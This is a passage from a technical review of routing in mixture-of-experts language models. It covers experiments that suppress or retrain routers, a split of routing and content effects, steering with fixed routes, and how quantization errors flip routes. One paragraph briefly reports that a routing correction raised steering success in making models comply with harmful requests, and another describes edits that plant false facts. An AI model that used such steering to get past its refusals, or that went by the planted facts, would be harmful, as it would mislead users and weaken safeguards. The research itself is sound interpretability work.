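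Suppressing the planning experts does not stop the model from planning, but it made a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more likely to wrap up after giving an answer. The researchers took 314 points in this model's reasoning where it had already given an answer and was about to begin a new stage, and let it continue from each point with and without the planning experts. With normal routing, the next plan opened a new line of thought 23 times and began to wrap up 23 times (the rest fitted neither group). With the experts suppressed, it opened a new line 11 times and began to wrap up 68 times. Suppression made almost no difference before the first answer, where the reasoning averaged 422 tokens with suppression and 441 without.

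The label "planning expert" therefore accurately describes when these experts run, but it is a poor guide to what happens without them. "Experts that help to start another check" would fit the results better. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng write that the associations do not establish what an expert causally controls, and they found that boosting experts linked to a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy.

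### Routes from correct and mistaken solutions

An intervention can also change a model's answer without passing on the information that researchers had read from the routing. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) shows this for a task in which the model judges whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct. In eight of nine mixture-of-experts models, a simple classifier could detect mistaken steps from the router logits, ranking a mistaken step above a correct one 80 to 88 percent of the time. The ninth, OLMoE, had no such classifier.

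The researchers then recorded router logits while a model read one solution and inserted them while it judged another, leaving the text unchanged. They measured the judgement as a margin, the average log-probability per token of the verdict "incorrect" minus that of "correct". For their first measure, $T$, they swapped logits between a correct and a mistaken version of the same solution and averaged how far each margin moved towards the other.

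A positive $T$ is easy to misread. Suppose the margin is −2 for the correct version and 2 for the mistaken one, and any foreign logits at all confuse the model enough to bring both margins to 0. Each margin has then moved 2 towards the other, so $T = 2$, although the inserted logits conveyed nothing about correctness. The second measure avoids this by keeping the judged text fixed and changing only the source:

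$$D = M(\text{logits from a mistaken step}) - M(\text{logits from a correct step})$$

where $M$ is the resulting margin and both sources come from another problem. In the example, $D$ is 0.

When Du and colleagues replaced the logits in all routed layers throughout the step, $T$ was positive in all nine models and larger than for random changes of the same size. But $D$ was clearly positive only in gpt-oss-20b, at 0.070 (95 percent interval 0.018 to 0.123). When they replaced the logits in a single layer, $D$ was indistinguishable from zero in every model. Logits from the paired solution flipped 6 to 23 percent of verdicts, and logits from a different problem flipped 7 to 35 percent, so a high flip rate does not show that the model has picked up the right information.

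The measure can detect such information, since $D$ was positive in eight of the nine models when Du and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one layer. The routing results may differ partly because the router logits hold far less information than the residual stream, so replacing them changes less. Du and colleagues changed whole sets of logits, so their routing result does not rule out that a few particular experts respond to mistakes.

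## Comparing the router's choice with other routes of equal cost

Boosting experts that the router ranked lower sometimes raised accuracy, which suggests the router does not always pick the experts best suited to a token. Yoon and colleagues tested this directly in four open models. They froze each model, replaced a token's route with others that run the same number of experts, and checked which route predicted the next token best.

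### Sampling routes for one token

The texts were solutions that the models had written themselves and that reached the correct answer. The problems came from MATH (a set of competition problems, of which they used the hardest level), two mathematics competitions called AIME and HMMT, and GPQA Diamond. For each token of a solution, the procedure was:

1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router logits.
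2. Add a random number to each of these logits and keep the top $k$ experts. Repeat this to get 32 alternative routes.
3. Run each route in the model's last layer, with recomputed gate weights.
4. Record the probability that each route gives to the token that actually came next in the solution.

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so step 2 is equivalent to drawing experts one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their softmax values. An expert whose logit is 1 higher than another's ranks above it 73 percent of the time, so the alternative routes tend to include experts with higher logits. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 32 candidates are a quarter of the layer's experts and allow about 10.5 million routes. In gpt-oss-20b, the candidates are all the experts in the layer.

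Editing the last layer keeps the comparison simple because no later layer can compensate for the change or route the token differently, and the predictions for other tokens stay the same. But the last layer may be unusual. Engmann and colleagues found that removing experts from OLMoE did the most damage in that layer.

### Confident, ambiguous and fragile tokens

Yoon and colleagues sorted tokens by the average probability that the sampled routes gave the actual next token. They called tokens with a high average "confident", those with a low average "fragile", and those in between "ambiguous". Sorting by the probability under the router's own route would have biased the result, because the router's bad choices would themselves have put tokens in the fragile group.

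In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78.7 percent of tokens were confident, and for these the best alternative beat the router's route by only 0.2 percentage points on average. For the 6.9 percent of tokens that were fragile, the router's route was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8 percent of the time, and the best alternative gave the next token a probability 20.4 percentage points higher. The same pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B.

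A second analysis, done to study a router change described below, gives similar figures in more detail. The last column shows how a route drawn at random from the 33 would rank.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 73.2% | 17.0% | 9.8% | – |
| Router's route is the best | 42.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Router's route is in the top 5 | 63.4% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
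| Router's route is in the top 10 | 76.1% | 25.5% | 37.2% | 30.3% |
| Probability with the router's route | 99.5% | 77.2% | 37.5% | – |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.1% | 56.6% | – |

The groups contrast partly because a given change in a word's score barely moves a probability that is already near 100 percent. In log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), the best route raises the average probabilities in the table by about 0.9 for confident tokens and 0.8 for the other two groups. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that changing the route moves the model's scores by similar amounts in all three groups.

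The ranks are the same on either scale, so they are better evidence that the router outperforms random choice on some tokens and not others. It picks the best of the 33 routes 14 times as often as chance on confident tokens, but its ranks on fragile tokens are close to those of a random draw.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, measured the router's softmax values in the same Qwen model. Averaged over tokens and layers, the value fell by more than 3.9 percentage points from the first-ranked expert to the fifth, but by less than 1.5 points from the fifth to the 32nd. The router's scores therefore differ little among most of the experts that the alternative routes use. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, report the related problem that experts useful for rare facts can get low router scores.

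### How much of the gap comes from selection

The best of many draws looks good even if the draws differ only by luck. If the probabilities from different routes follow a bell curve, the best of 32 lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of 10 points between routes would therefore produce a gap of about 20 points over an average route, even if no information available to the router could have identified the best route. The gap shows how much the route matters for a token, but not how much a better router would gain.

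The low rate of best choices is also weaker evidence against the router than it looks. A router that always chose a route better than 84 percent of the alternatives would beat all 32 of them only 0.4 percent of the time ($0.84^{32}$), less often than the real router does on fragile tokens. But the hypothetical router's choice would almost always be in the top ten, while the real router's is there only 37.2 percent of the time. The evidence against the real router is that its overall ranking is so close to chance.

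Another problem is that the experimenters identify the best route using the token that came next, which is not available to the router. On a fragile token, several continuations may be equally good. If a solution could continue with "so" or "hence", and the model happened to write "so", the best route is the one that favours "so". If the model had written "hence", a different route would have been best, although both words lead to the same answer. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate how much routing could improve where the recorded token was a lucky sample. Using only correct solutions ensures that the recorded token led to a correct answer, but other tokens might have done so too.

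Zibakhsh, Samragh and colleagues (2025), in *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, used the same kind of sampling without using the answer. For each token, they ran the model with several noisy sets of routes and averaged the predicted probabilities. With 32 samples, OLMoE's perplexity on WikiText-103 fell to the level they estimate for a model of the same kind with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 times as many as OLMoE has. The alternative routes therefore provide useful information that the usual route omits. But an average of several imperfect predictions can be better than any one of them, so the gain does not show that the router chose badly.

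Zibakhsh and colleagues also found that scaling the Gumbel noise by more than 0.5 consistently hurt performance, and their automatic tuning tended to reduce the noise in the first and last layers. Yoon and colleagues used a scale of 1.0 in the last layer, so some of their alternative routes may be poor, although the settings are not directly comparable because they changed only one layer. This matters little for finding out whether a better route exists, but it makes ranking close to chance among these routes a weak result for the router.

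### The missing gradient for unselected experts

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training, where the loss depends only on the route that ran. Let $y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j E_j(x)$ be the combined output of the selected experts, with renormalised gate weights. The gradient of the loss $L$ for one token with respect to the router logit $s_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} g_i\,\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\bigl(E_i(x) - y\bigr) & \text{if } i \in S \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

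Training raises a selected expert's logit if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss, and lowers the logit otherwise. An unselected expert gets no gradient for its logit or its parameters.

In the four-expert layer from the earlier example, the router selects experts 1 and 2. Training the layer to raise the target word's score pushes expert 1's logit up and expert 2's down. Replacing expert 2 with expert 3 would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.98, but the gradient would be the same if expert 3 lowered the score. Expert 3's effect on the score can influence the router's training only once expert 2's logit has fallen far enough for expert 3 to take its place.

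In a model such as OLMoE, which does not renormalise, the logits of unselected experts also get a gradient because they appear in the softmax denominator. For an unselected expert $i$ with softmax value $g_i$, this gradient is $-g_i\,(\partial L/\partial y)\cdot y$. It depends on $y$, the output of the experts that ran, but not on what expert $i$ would have computed.

A load-balancing loss reaches unselected experts too. In the version used for the Switch Transformer, its gradient for one token's logit is proportional to

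$$p_i\Bigl(f_i - \sum_{j} p_j f_j\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's softmax value for expert $i$ and $f_i$ is the share of all routing slots in the batch that went to that expert. The term pushes heavily used experts down and lightly used ones up. This makes the router try more experts during training, but it does not depend on whether they would help with the token. Yoon and colleagues argue that the same is true of the other common balancing methods.

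The formulas show that this information is missing for a single token, but not how much harm this does. The router also learns from similar tokens for which other experts ran, and the same training taught it to route confident tokens well. Testing whether the missing gradient causes the failure on fragile tokens would require training models with and without that gradient, which Yoon and colleagues propose as the next step.

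Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, made such a comparison on an artificial task where the right choice is known. Each target is a weighted sum of three vectors from a fixed list, and the model must learn which three to select. With ordinary top-k training, the selector's first choice was right 89.0 percent of the time when the list had 64 vectors, 66.7 percent with 128, 4.0 percent with 256 and 0.6 percent with 512. Their method draws the selection at random during training and adds a term that makes a selection more likely if its loss was lower than that of the other examples in the batch. With this method, the first choice was right 47.6 percent of the time with 512 vectors.

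They also trained very small mixture-of-experts language models on WikiText-103, with three experts running for each token. The table gives the perplexity of models with a single mixture-of-experts layer.

| Training method | 8 experts | 32 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 86.33 | 86.66 | 85.82 |
| Random selection, no extra term | 84.80 | 77.97 | 74.39 |
| Random selection with the extra term | 84.12 | 76.58 | 71.84 |

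With ordinary training, the models gained almost nothing from 16 times as many experts. Most of the improvement came from drawing experts at random during training, and the extra term added only 2.6 points to a gain of 11.4 at 128 experts. So the lack of variety in the routes may do more harm than the lack of a direct signal about which route was better. The extra term mattered more on the artificial task with 512 vectors, where random selection alone reached only 11.9 percent. The language models are all tiny, and Gong and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

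Similarly, Kim and Kang argue in *Exploration-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Expert Routing Improvement in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that training typically does not explicitly teach the router to choose suitable experts. They run the model with its own routes and again with a fraction of the routing decisions changed at random, then use the difference in performance to train the router.

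### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether a router could learn to find some of the better routes. They retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, about 0.001 percent of the parameters. For each model, the training text was roughly 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems.

They used only tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90 percent. For each one, they sampled alternative routes as before and kept the best, $r^+$, if it beat the router's current route, $r^-$. The training loss for the token is

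$$\ell = -\Delta \log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{i \in r^+ \setminus r^-} \delta_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{i \in r^- \setminus r^+} \delta_i\Bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement in next-token loss, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\delta_i$ is the change in expert $i$'s logit since the start of the retraining. Experts that appear in both routes drop out of the formula. If the two routes share six of their eight experts, training raises the logits of the two that only the better route has and lowers those of the two that it lacks.

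The test problems were 60 from AIME and 30 from HMMT. For each problem, the original and retrained models wrote $n = 160$ solutions, and the measure was pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ solutions is correct. If $c$ of the $n$ solutions are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

A problem with 16 correct solutions out of 160 has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@10 of 66 percent.

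In both models and on both competitions, the retrained version had a higher pass@K at most values of $K$, and the 95 percent intervals did not overlap at some of them. Yoon and colleagues describe the shifts as small and present the retraining as a check that reachable improvements exist, rather than as a method for improving models.

Even a small gain from retraining the router is stronger evidence than a gap of 20 points between routes. The retrained router had to choose without knowing the next token, on problems it had not trained on, and the model ran its usual number of experts without trying several routes. If the best routes had scored higher only by luck, training the router to imitate them would not have helped. The gain also shows that better answers were possible with the frozen experts, so at least some of the errors come from the routing.

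The intervals, however, reflect only the randomness of the 160 solutions per problem, not the choice of problems or the variation between training runs. The retraining also used the model's own correct solutions, and more training on correct mathematics might help a little with any method. Training the same router on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss would show how much the comparison of routes adds.

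A higher pass@K can also come from more varied answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues kept the top five experts for each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32. This lowered the success rate by only 0.1 percent on 79 competition problems that the model solved reliably, and raised pass@32 on GPQA Diamond from 85.4 to 91.9 percent. The random draws produce different lines of reasoning, so at least one of 32 attempts is more likely to succeed even though the method does not identify better routes.

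The retrained router does not seem to work by making the model's answers more varied, since that would probably raise the share of uncertain tokens. In text that the model wrote with this router, the share of fragile tokens fell from 9.8 to 8.2 percent and the share of confident tokens rose from 73.2 to 75.8 percent.

Yoon and colleagues also applied the retrained router to text written by the original model, which isolates the change in routing. The retrained router picked the best route for 1.9 percent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 percent, and for 2.4 percent of ambiguous tokens, up from 1.2 percent. Both new rates are still below the 3 percent expected by chance.

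Retraining the router raised the average probability of the next token only slightly, from 89.6 to about 89.8 percent, with the three groups weighted by size. Always using the best sampled route would have raised it to 93.6 percent, so by this measure retraining achieved roughly a twentieth of the apparent room for improvement. A longer or better training run might achieve more, but much of the rest may be impossible for any router that chooses without access to the correct token.

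### Regular routing on tokens where the route hardly matters

Retraining also changed the routing on confident tokens, which make up most of the text. The share of best choices on these tokens fell from 42.7 to 27.0 percent on the same text, while the average probability of the next token only fell from 99.5 to 99.4 percent. The size of a routing change does not show whether it helps, harms or does nothing.

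A regular pattern in a single model may likewise come mostly from tokens for which the route makes no difference to the prediction. Ordinary routing statistics are especially prone to this problem because they count every token equally. In the table above, confident tokens make up 73 percent of the text but only about 6 percent of the total difference between the router's routes and the best ones. Fragile tokens make up a tenth of the text and account for almost half of that difference. Researchers could compute usage or specialisation separately for each group to see whether a pattern also holds where the choice of route affects the prediction.

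"Hardly matters" applies here only to alternatives from the router's top 32 experts, tested in one layer at a time. Yoon and colleagues leave open whether the effects of better routes in several layers would add up or cancel out. Larger changes can alter the output far more, as the forced clock-time path did in the same Qwen model.

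## Separating a change of route from a change of content

Yoon and colleagues changed a token's route while the text stayed the same. In ordinary use, routes change because the text changes, which also gives the experts different hidden states, so a change in the output could come from the new route or the new hidden states. In *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) split the change in a layer's output into a part caused by the route and a part caused by the hidden states, and tested the two parts separately.

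Caruzzo and colleagues take their example from self-distillation, a training method in which a model learns to answer a question as it would after reading a worked demonstration. The teacher and student are the same model with the same weights, but only the teacher has the demonstration in its prompt, so the router may send the same word of the question to different experts in the two runs. The researchers froze the weights and compared the runs before any training, so their results don't cover differences that build up over many training steps.

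### Splitting the change in a layer's output

For one token in one layer, let $x$ be the hidden state and $g_i$ the gate weights in the run without the demonstration, and let $\hat x$ and $\hat g_i$ be the same quantities in the run with it. Experts outside the route have a gate weight of 0. The combined output of the routed experts then changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_i \hat g_i\,E_i(\hat x) - \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

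Adding and subtracting $\sum_i \hat g_i\,E_i(x)$, which is what the new gate weights would produce from the old hidden state, gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_i (\hat g_i - g_i)\,E_i(x)}_{A} + \underbrace{\sum_i \hat g_i\,\bigl(E_i(\hat x) - E_i(x)\bigr)}_{B}$$

Term A is the part of the change that comes from the gate weights, with the content held fixed, and term B is the part that comes from the content, with the gate weights held fixed. The two terms add up exactly to the total change. A dense model has no router, so its whole change would be in term B.

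For example, a layer might have two experts that both run, and we can reduce each expert's output to a single number, its effect on one word's score.

| | Without demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight of expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gate weight of expert 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Output of expert 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Output of expert 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The sum rises by 0.9. Term A is $-0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.6$, and term B is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. The demonstration raises the word's score by changing the content, while the change in gate weights lowers it. Someone who saw only the different gate weights and the higher score might have attributed the rise to the routing.

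If expert 2's output without the demonstration had also been 2, A would have been zero, even though the gate weights would have changed just as much. A therefore depends on how much the experts' outputs differ, which comparing routes cannot measure.

The split can also be made by applying the change in gate weights to the new content instead of the old. In the example, A is then $-0.2 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.8$, and B is 1.7. Caruzzo and colleagues always used the old content, which was the student's.

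### Exposure

The rest of the network reads the residual stream, so the same A matters less if the stream is long compared with what the layer adds to it. Caruzzo and colleagues call the length of A divided by the length of the stream its exposure. If $r$ is the residual stream and $y$ is the output of all the layer's experts, including any shared ones, then

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{\lVert A\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert} \times \frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

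They measured these ratios in seven models on 200 biomedical questions from PubMedQA and 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each cell below gives the PubMedQA value first.

| Model | Shared expert | A relative to expert output | Expert output relative to stream | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | no | 0.133 / 0.139 | 0.174 / 0.178 | 0.019 / 0.021 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | no | 0.094 / 0.110 | 0.271 / 0.283 | 0.022 / 0.028 |
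| Phi-3.5-MoE | no | 0.106 / 0.110 | 0.246 / 0.262 | 0.023 / 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | yes | 0.090 / 0.102 | 0.356 / 0.364 | 0.027 / 0.033 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | yes | 0.085 / 0.102 | 0.464 / 0.500 | 0.036 / 0.048 |
| Gravity-16B-A3B | yes | 0.098 / 0.108 | 0.470 / 0.511 | 0.044 / 0.053 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | no | 0.124 / 0.122 | 0.481 / 0.515 | 0.056 / 0.061 |

Relative to the experts' output, A varies only between 0.085 and 0.139, while exposure varies about threefold, from 0.019 to 0.061. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the largest A relative to its experts' output but the smallest exposure, because its experts' output is only about a sixth as long as the stream, compared with about half as long in OLMoE. Ranking these models by how much their routing disturbs a layer would therefore mislead readers about how much of the disturbance reaches later layers.

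Exposure rises with the length of the experts' output relative to the stream, with rank correlations of 0.96 on PubMedQA and 1.00 on GSM8K. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because exposure is the product of two ratios and closely follows one when the other hardly varies.

The ratio of A to expert output does not stay within the narrow range in all models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 0.188 on PubMedQA and 0.200 on GSM8K, with an exposure of 0.030. The 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2 stayed within the range, at 0.114 and 0.139. Leaving out the usual chat formatting changed the ratio by 0.017 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost a third of the range's width.

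Beyonder-4x7B-v3, whose developer merged four models with a shared dense ancestor, fell far below the range, at 0.014 and 0.011. Caruzzo and colleagues had predicted it would be above the range. The gate weights changed by ordinary amounts, but the four experts probably compute similar things, so moving weight between them has little effect, as in the example with two identical outputs.

### Scaling down the shared expert

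A shared expert could limit the effect of routing changes by contributing a large part of the layer's output regardless of the router's choices. This isn't clear from the seven models, since the three with shared experts have middling exposures. Caruzzo and colleagues therefore tested it within individual models, multiplying the shared expert's output in every layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gravity-16B-A3B by a factor between 1 and 0 and measuring A again. The table shows the results on PubMedQA, with exposure now measured against the stream after the layer has added its output.

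| Shared output multiplied by | Exposure, DeepSeek | Length of A, DeepSeek | Exposure, Gravity | Length of A, Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0245 | 1.00 | 0.0403 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.0278 | 1.10 | 0.0451 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.0315 | 1.21 | 0.0522 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.0375 | 1.41 | 0.0610 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.0395 | 1.57 | 0.0769 | 1.69 |

Exposure rises steadily as the shared expert weakens. Part of that rise could come from the stream getting shorter, which makes A larger relative to it. Caruzzo and colleagues tested this by keeping A at its original length and letting only the stream change. Exposure then stayed almost flat, reaching at most 0.0250 in DeepSeek and 0.0408 in Gravity, so most of the rise comes from A growing. They conclude that the shared expert keeps the routes of the two runs similar.

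This is geometrically plausible. Suppose the hidden states in the two runs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If a shared expert adds (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are only 16 degrees apart, and a router will tend to treat them alike. On this account, the specific content of the shared expert's output matters less than its size and its similarity across the two runs. A further control partly supports this. When all three interventions changed the later layers' input equally, replacing the shared output with different content of the same size increased A the least, adding noise increased it more, and removing the output increased it the most. In Gravity, though, replacing the content still increased A by up to 23 percent on average, so the content has some effect.

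Removing the shared expert altogether damages the model heavily. In DeepSeek, the overlap with the original routes fell to 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical routes, so the smaller reductions are better evidence. A third model, Moonlight-16B-A3B, failed the criterion the researchers had set in advance, and they excluded it from the conclusion. Its exposure on PubMedQA rose from 0.024 to 0.082 as they reduced the shared output to a quarter, then fell to 0.052 when they removed that output.

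Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, avoided this damage by training matched 498-million-parameter models with and without shared experts. When they replaced the learned router with uniform random routing in one early or middle layer at a time, perplexity rose much less in the model with shared experts. They also sampled routes from the router's own probabilities and measured how much the layer's output varied. The variance, a squared quantity, was about ten times smaller with shared experts, so the typical distance between outputs was about three times smaller.

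Both experiments suggest that shared experts limit the effect of routing changes, but the two groups emphasise different reasons. In Li and colleagues' models, the shared experts dominate the output, so changing the route alters only a small part of it. Caruzzo and colleagues find that the routes themselves change less.

### Injecting each term separately

The length of A doesn't show how it affects the model's predictions, because a short vector in the right direction can change the next word when a longer one would not. Caruzzo and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered intervention on OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded A for every layer, added it to the run without the demonstration, and counted how often the most probable next token changed. They compared this with the effects of adding random vectors of the same length and of the real demonstration.

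On PubMedQA, injecting A in every layer changed 3.1 to 4.0 percent of the top predictions. This was 40 to 45 percent of the effect of the real demonstration, which implies that the demonstration changed roughly 7 to 10 percent. Routing differences can therefore change the output, but random vectors of equal length reproduced 58 to 74 percent of the changes that A caused.

A comparison with equal-size noise is needed because almost any sufficiently long vector, added in every layer, will change some predictions. If two words have probabilities of 30 and 29 percent, a slight disturbance can reverse their order. A random vector of the same length as A contains no information about which experts gained or lost weight, so any effect it reproduces is not evidence that the particular change of route mattered. If the effects of length and direction add up, the direction of A accounts for about 10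 to 19 percent of the demonstration's effect.

Term B's effect was 5.6 to 80 times that of noise of the same length, while term A's was only 1.54 to 2.05 times that of noise of its own length. (These ratios apparently use another measure of the change in output, since the counts of changed predictions would give 1.35 to 1.72 for A.) B is 1.6 to 4.1 times as long as A in the seven models, but this cannot explain its larger relative effect, because each term is compared with noise of its own length. The direction of the content change therefore matters far more than the direction of the routing change.

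Exposure did not predict these effects. OLMoE has almost three times the exposure of Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet the three models differed by less than a third in the share of predictions that A changed. Caruzzo and colleagues recommend checking exposure first and running an intervention wherever the effect on behaviour matters.

The patches tested only the version of A that uses the student's content. The mirror-image version has nearly the same length, but the two vectors typically differ by 36 to 65 percent of A's length, which puts them roughly 20 to 40 degrees apart, so the second version could have a stronger or weaker effect on the output. The split between A and B is also calculated separately in each layer. Changing the route in an early layer alters the hidden states that later layers receive, so part of B in those layers may come from earlier routing. Injecting A in every layer captures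 some of this, because its effects carry forward, but the injected vectors may combine differently than they do when the model reads a real demonstration.

These results cover one kind of change, adding a worked demonstration to a prompt, and are based on next-token predictions rather than finished answers. They are compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, who searched for the most helpful route for each token, because a better route may exist even if a demonstration does not produce it.

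### How strict the noise control is

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. In the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B's residual stream, the typical cosine similarity between the two is about 0.02. A random vector is therefore unlikely to push along any direction the model uses heavily. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) confirmed that random directions in Qwen3-14B, a dense model, occupy only a narrow, nearly perpendicular region.

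Outperforming noise is therefore weak evidence that a direction is specific to a task. This matters more for B than for A. A large lead over noise could arise partly because B resembles ordinary activity in the model, whatever that activity is about. A small lead over such a weak baseline is harder to explain away.

For comparison, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors in four dense models. Researchers add these vectors to the residual stream to push a model towards a behaviour. On held-out questions, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while noise of equal length raised it by 0.1. The steering vectors also clearly outperformed two stricter controls. For the first, Raj reversed the examples at random before computing the vector, which kept the data and method the same but removed the meaning. The second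 used random vectors strong enough to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did.

One weakness of reversing examples is that some of the resulting vectors still point largely in the original direction. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of theirs had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. Other structured vectors of the same length can also work as well as the intended one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering directions in two dense models. The Llama model responded selectively to the task's own direction, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same length.

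A stricter control for A would move the same amount of gate weight among other experts, or inject the A recorded for a different question. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a similar baseline for dense models, which uses differences between real activations. If such vectors disturb the model more than random noise does, even less of A's effect would depend on the particular experts involved.

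### Steering with the routing held fixed

If a change in behaviour comes mostly from a change of content, it should be possible to steer a mixture-of-experts model without changing its routes. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models. They built a steering vector from the hidden states of contrasting examples, such as true and false answers to the same question. They then removed the part of the vector visible to the router, using the same linear algebra with which Ye and colleagues separated the visible and blind parts of the hidden state.

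That keeps the logits unchanged only in the edited layer, because the edit alters what later routers receive. Zhang and colleagues therefore corrected the hidden state again in between two thirds and five sixths of the layers. If $x$ is the hidden state in the unedited run, $\hat x$ the one in the edited run, and the columns of $V$ span what the router reads, the corrected state is

$$\tilde x = x + (I - VV^\top)(\hat x - x)$$

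This run uses the router logits of the unedited run, so the gate weights are the same and A is zero apart from small numerical errors. The remaining change in the routed output comes from the change in content.

On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which contrasts true answers with common misconceptions, average accuracy rose from 41.0 to 58.6 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for an ordinary steering method. In a second test, the researchers tried to replace known facts with false ones. The share of facts for which the model ranked the false answer above the true one rose from 16.8 to 96.3 percent. But the edits also changed neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris. The share of such neighbouring facts that survived fell from 85.0 to 22.9 percent.

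So far, this agrees with Caruzzo and colleagues, since a change of content is enough to change behaviour strongly. Zhang and colleagues also argue that behaviour can change along nearly the same routes. When they added a prefix meant to make the model refuse coding and translation requests, the routing of the requests changed by only 0.01 and 0.03, on a scale where 0 means identical routing probabilities. The difference between coding and translation requests was 0.41. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion because the prefixed requests contain the same words as the originals, while coding and translation requests do not.

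The two studies are harder to reconcile on whether unwanted routing changes matter. In Mixtral, Zhang and colleagues raised the average success rate of four existing steering methods from 9.5 to 51.8 percent by keeping the routing decisions of the unedited run. Across all six models, adding the routing correction to the same steering vector raised its success rate from 14.6 to 53.3 percent in a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The correction also changes the hidden states that the experts receive, so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing. The Mixtral comparison isolates it better but covers only one model.

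The size of the edit may explain the disagreement. Steering can move hidden states much further than a change of text does. In the dense models that Shih and colleagues studied, effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural change. The choice of anchor also matters more for large edits. Caruzzo and colleagues injected the routing change computed on the original content, whereas keeping the old routes in a steered model removes the routing change as it acts on the edited content. These two routing changes are nearly the same when the experts' outputs change little, but they can differ greatly when the edit is large. Measuring both versions of A in a steered model, at several edit strengths, would show whether routing starts to matter only when the hidden states are far from their natural values.

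## Transplanting routes between a clean and a quantized run

Researchers can also separate routing from content over a whole run of a model by recording the routes in one run, imposing them on another and measuring the loss. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, used this method to study the errors that arise when a model stores numbers at low precision. These errors change the hidden states, which in turn changes the routes. Gu measured how much of the damage comes through the routes and tested whether the router's scores can be used to identify which route changes do harm.

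### How a rounding error changes a route

While generating text, a transformer stores each token's key and value vectors in a key-value cache, so that its attention heads can reuse them for later tokens instead of recomputing them. Quantizing the cache rounds its numbers to a few levels (16 with 4 bits), which saves memory but adds small errors.

The savings matter for long texts. *SAW-INT4* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 4 Scout, whose weights take up 218 GB but whose cache would need about 1.8 TiB for a single text of 10 million tokens.

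Gu simulated 4-bit storage in OLMoE-1B-7B by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of a step size. The step is one seventh of the largest absolute value for that token and attention head. If the largest value is 3.5, the step is 0.5, so 1.3 becomes 1.5 and 0.2 becomes 0. The router kept its usual precision, so its choices could change only because attention read rounded values and produced a slightly different hidden state.

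A slight difference in router logits can change which experts are selected, because top-k selection has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a router selects eight experts, and the eighth-ranked expert has a logit of 1.00 while the ninth has 0.95. An error that lowers the eighth expert's logit by 0.03 and raises the ninth's by 0.03 reverses their order, so the router selects the ninth instead. The new expert gets nearly the same gate weight as the old one, but its output may be very different.

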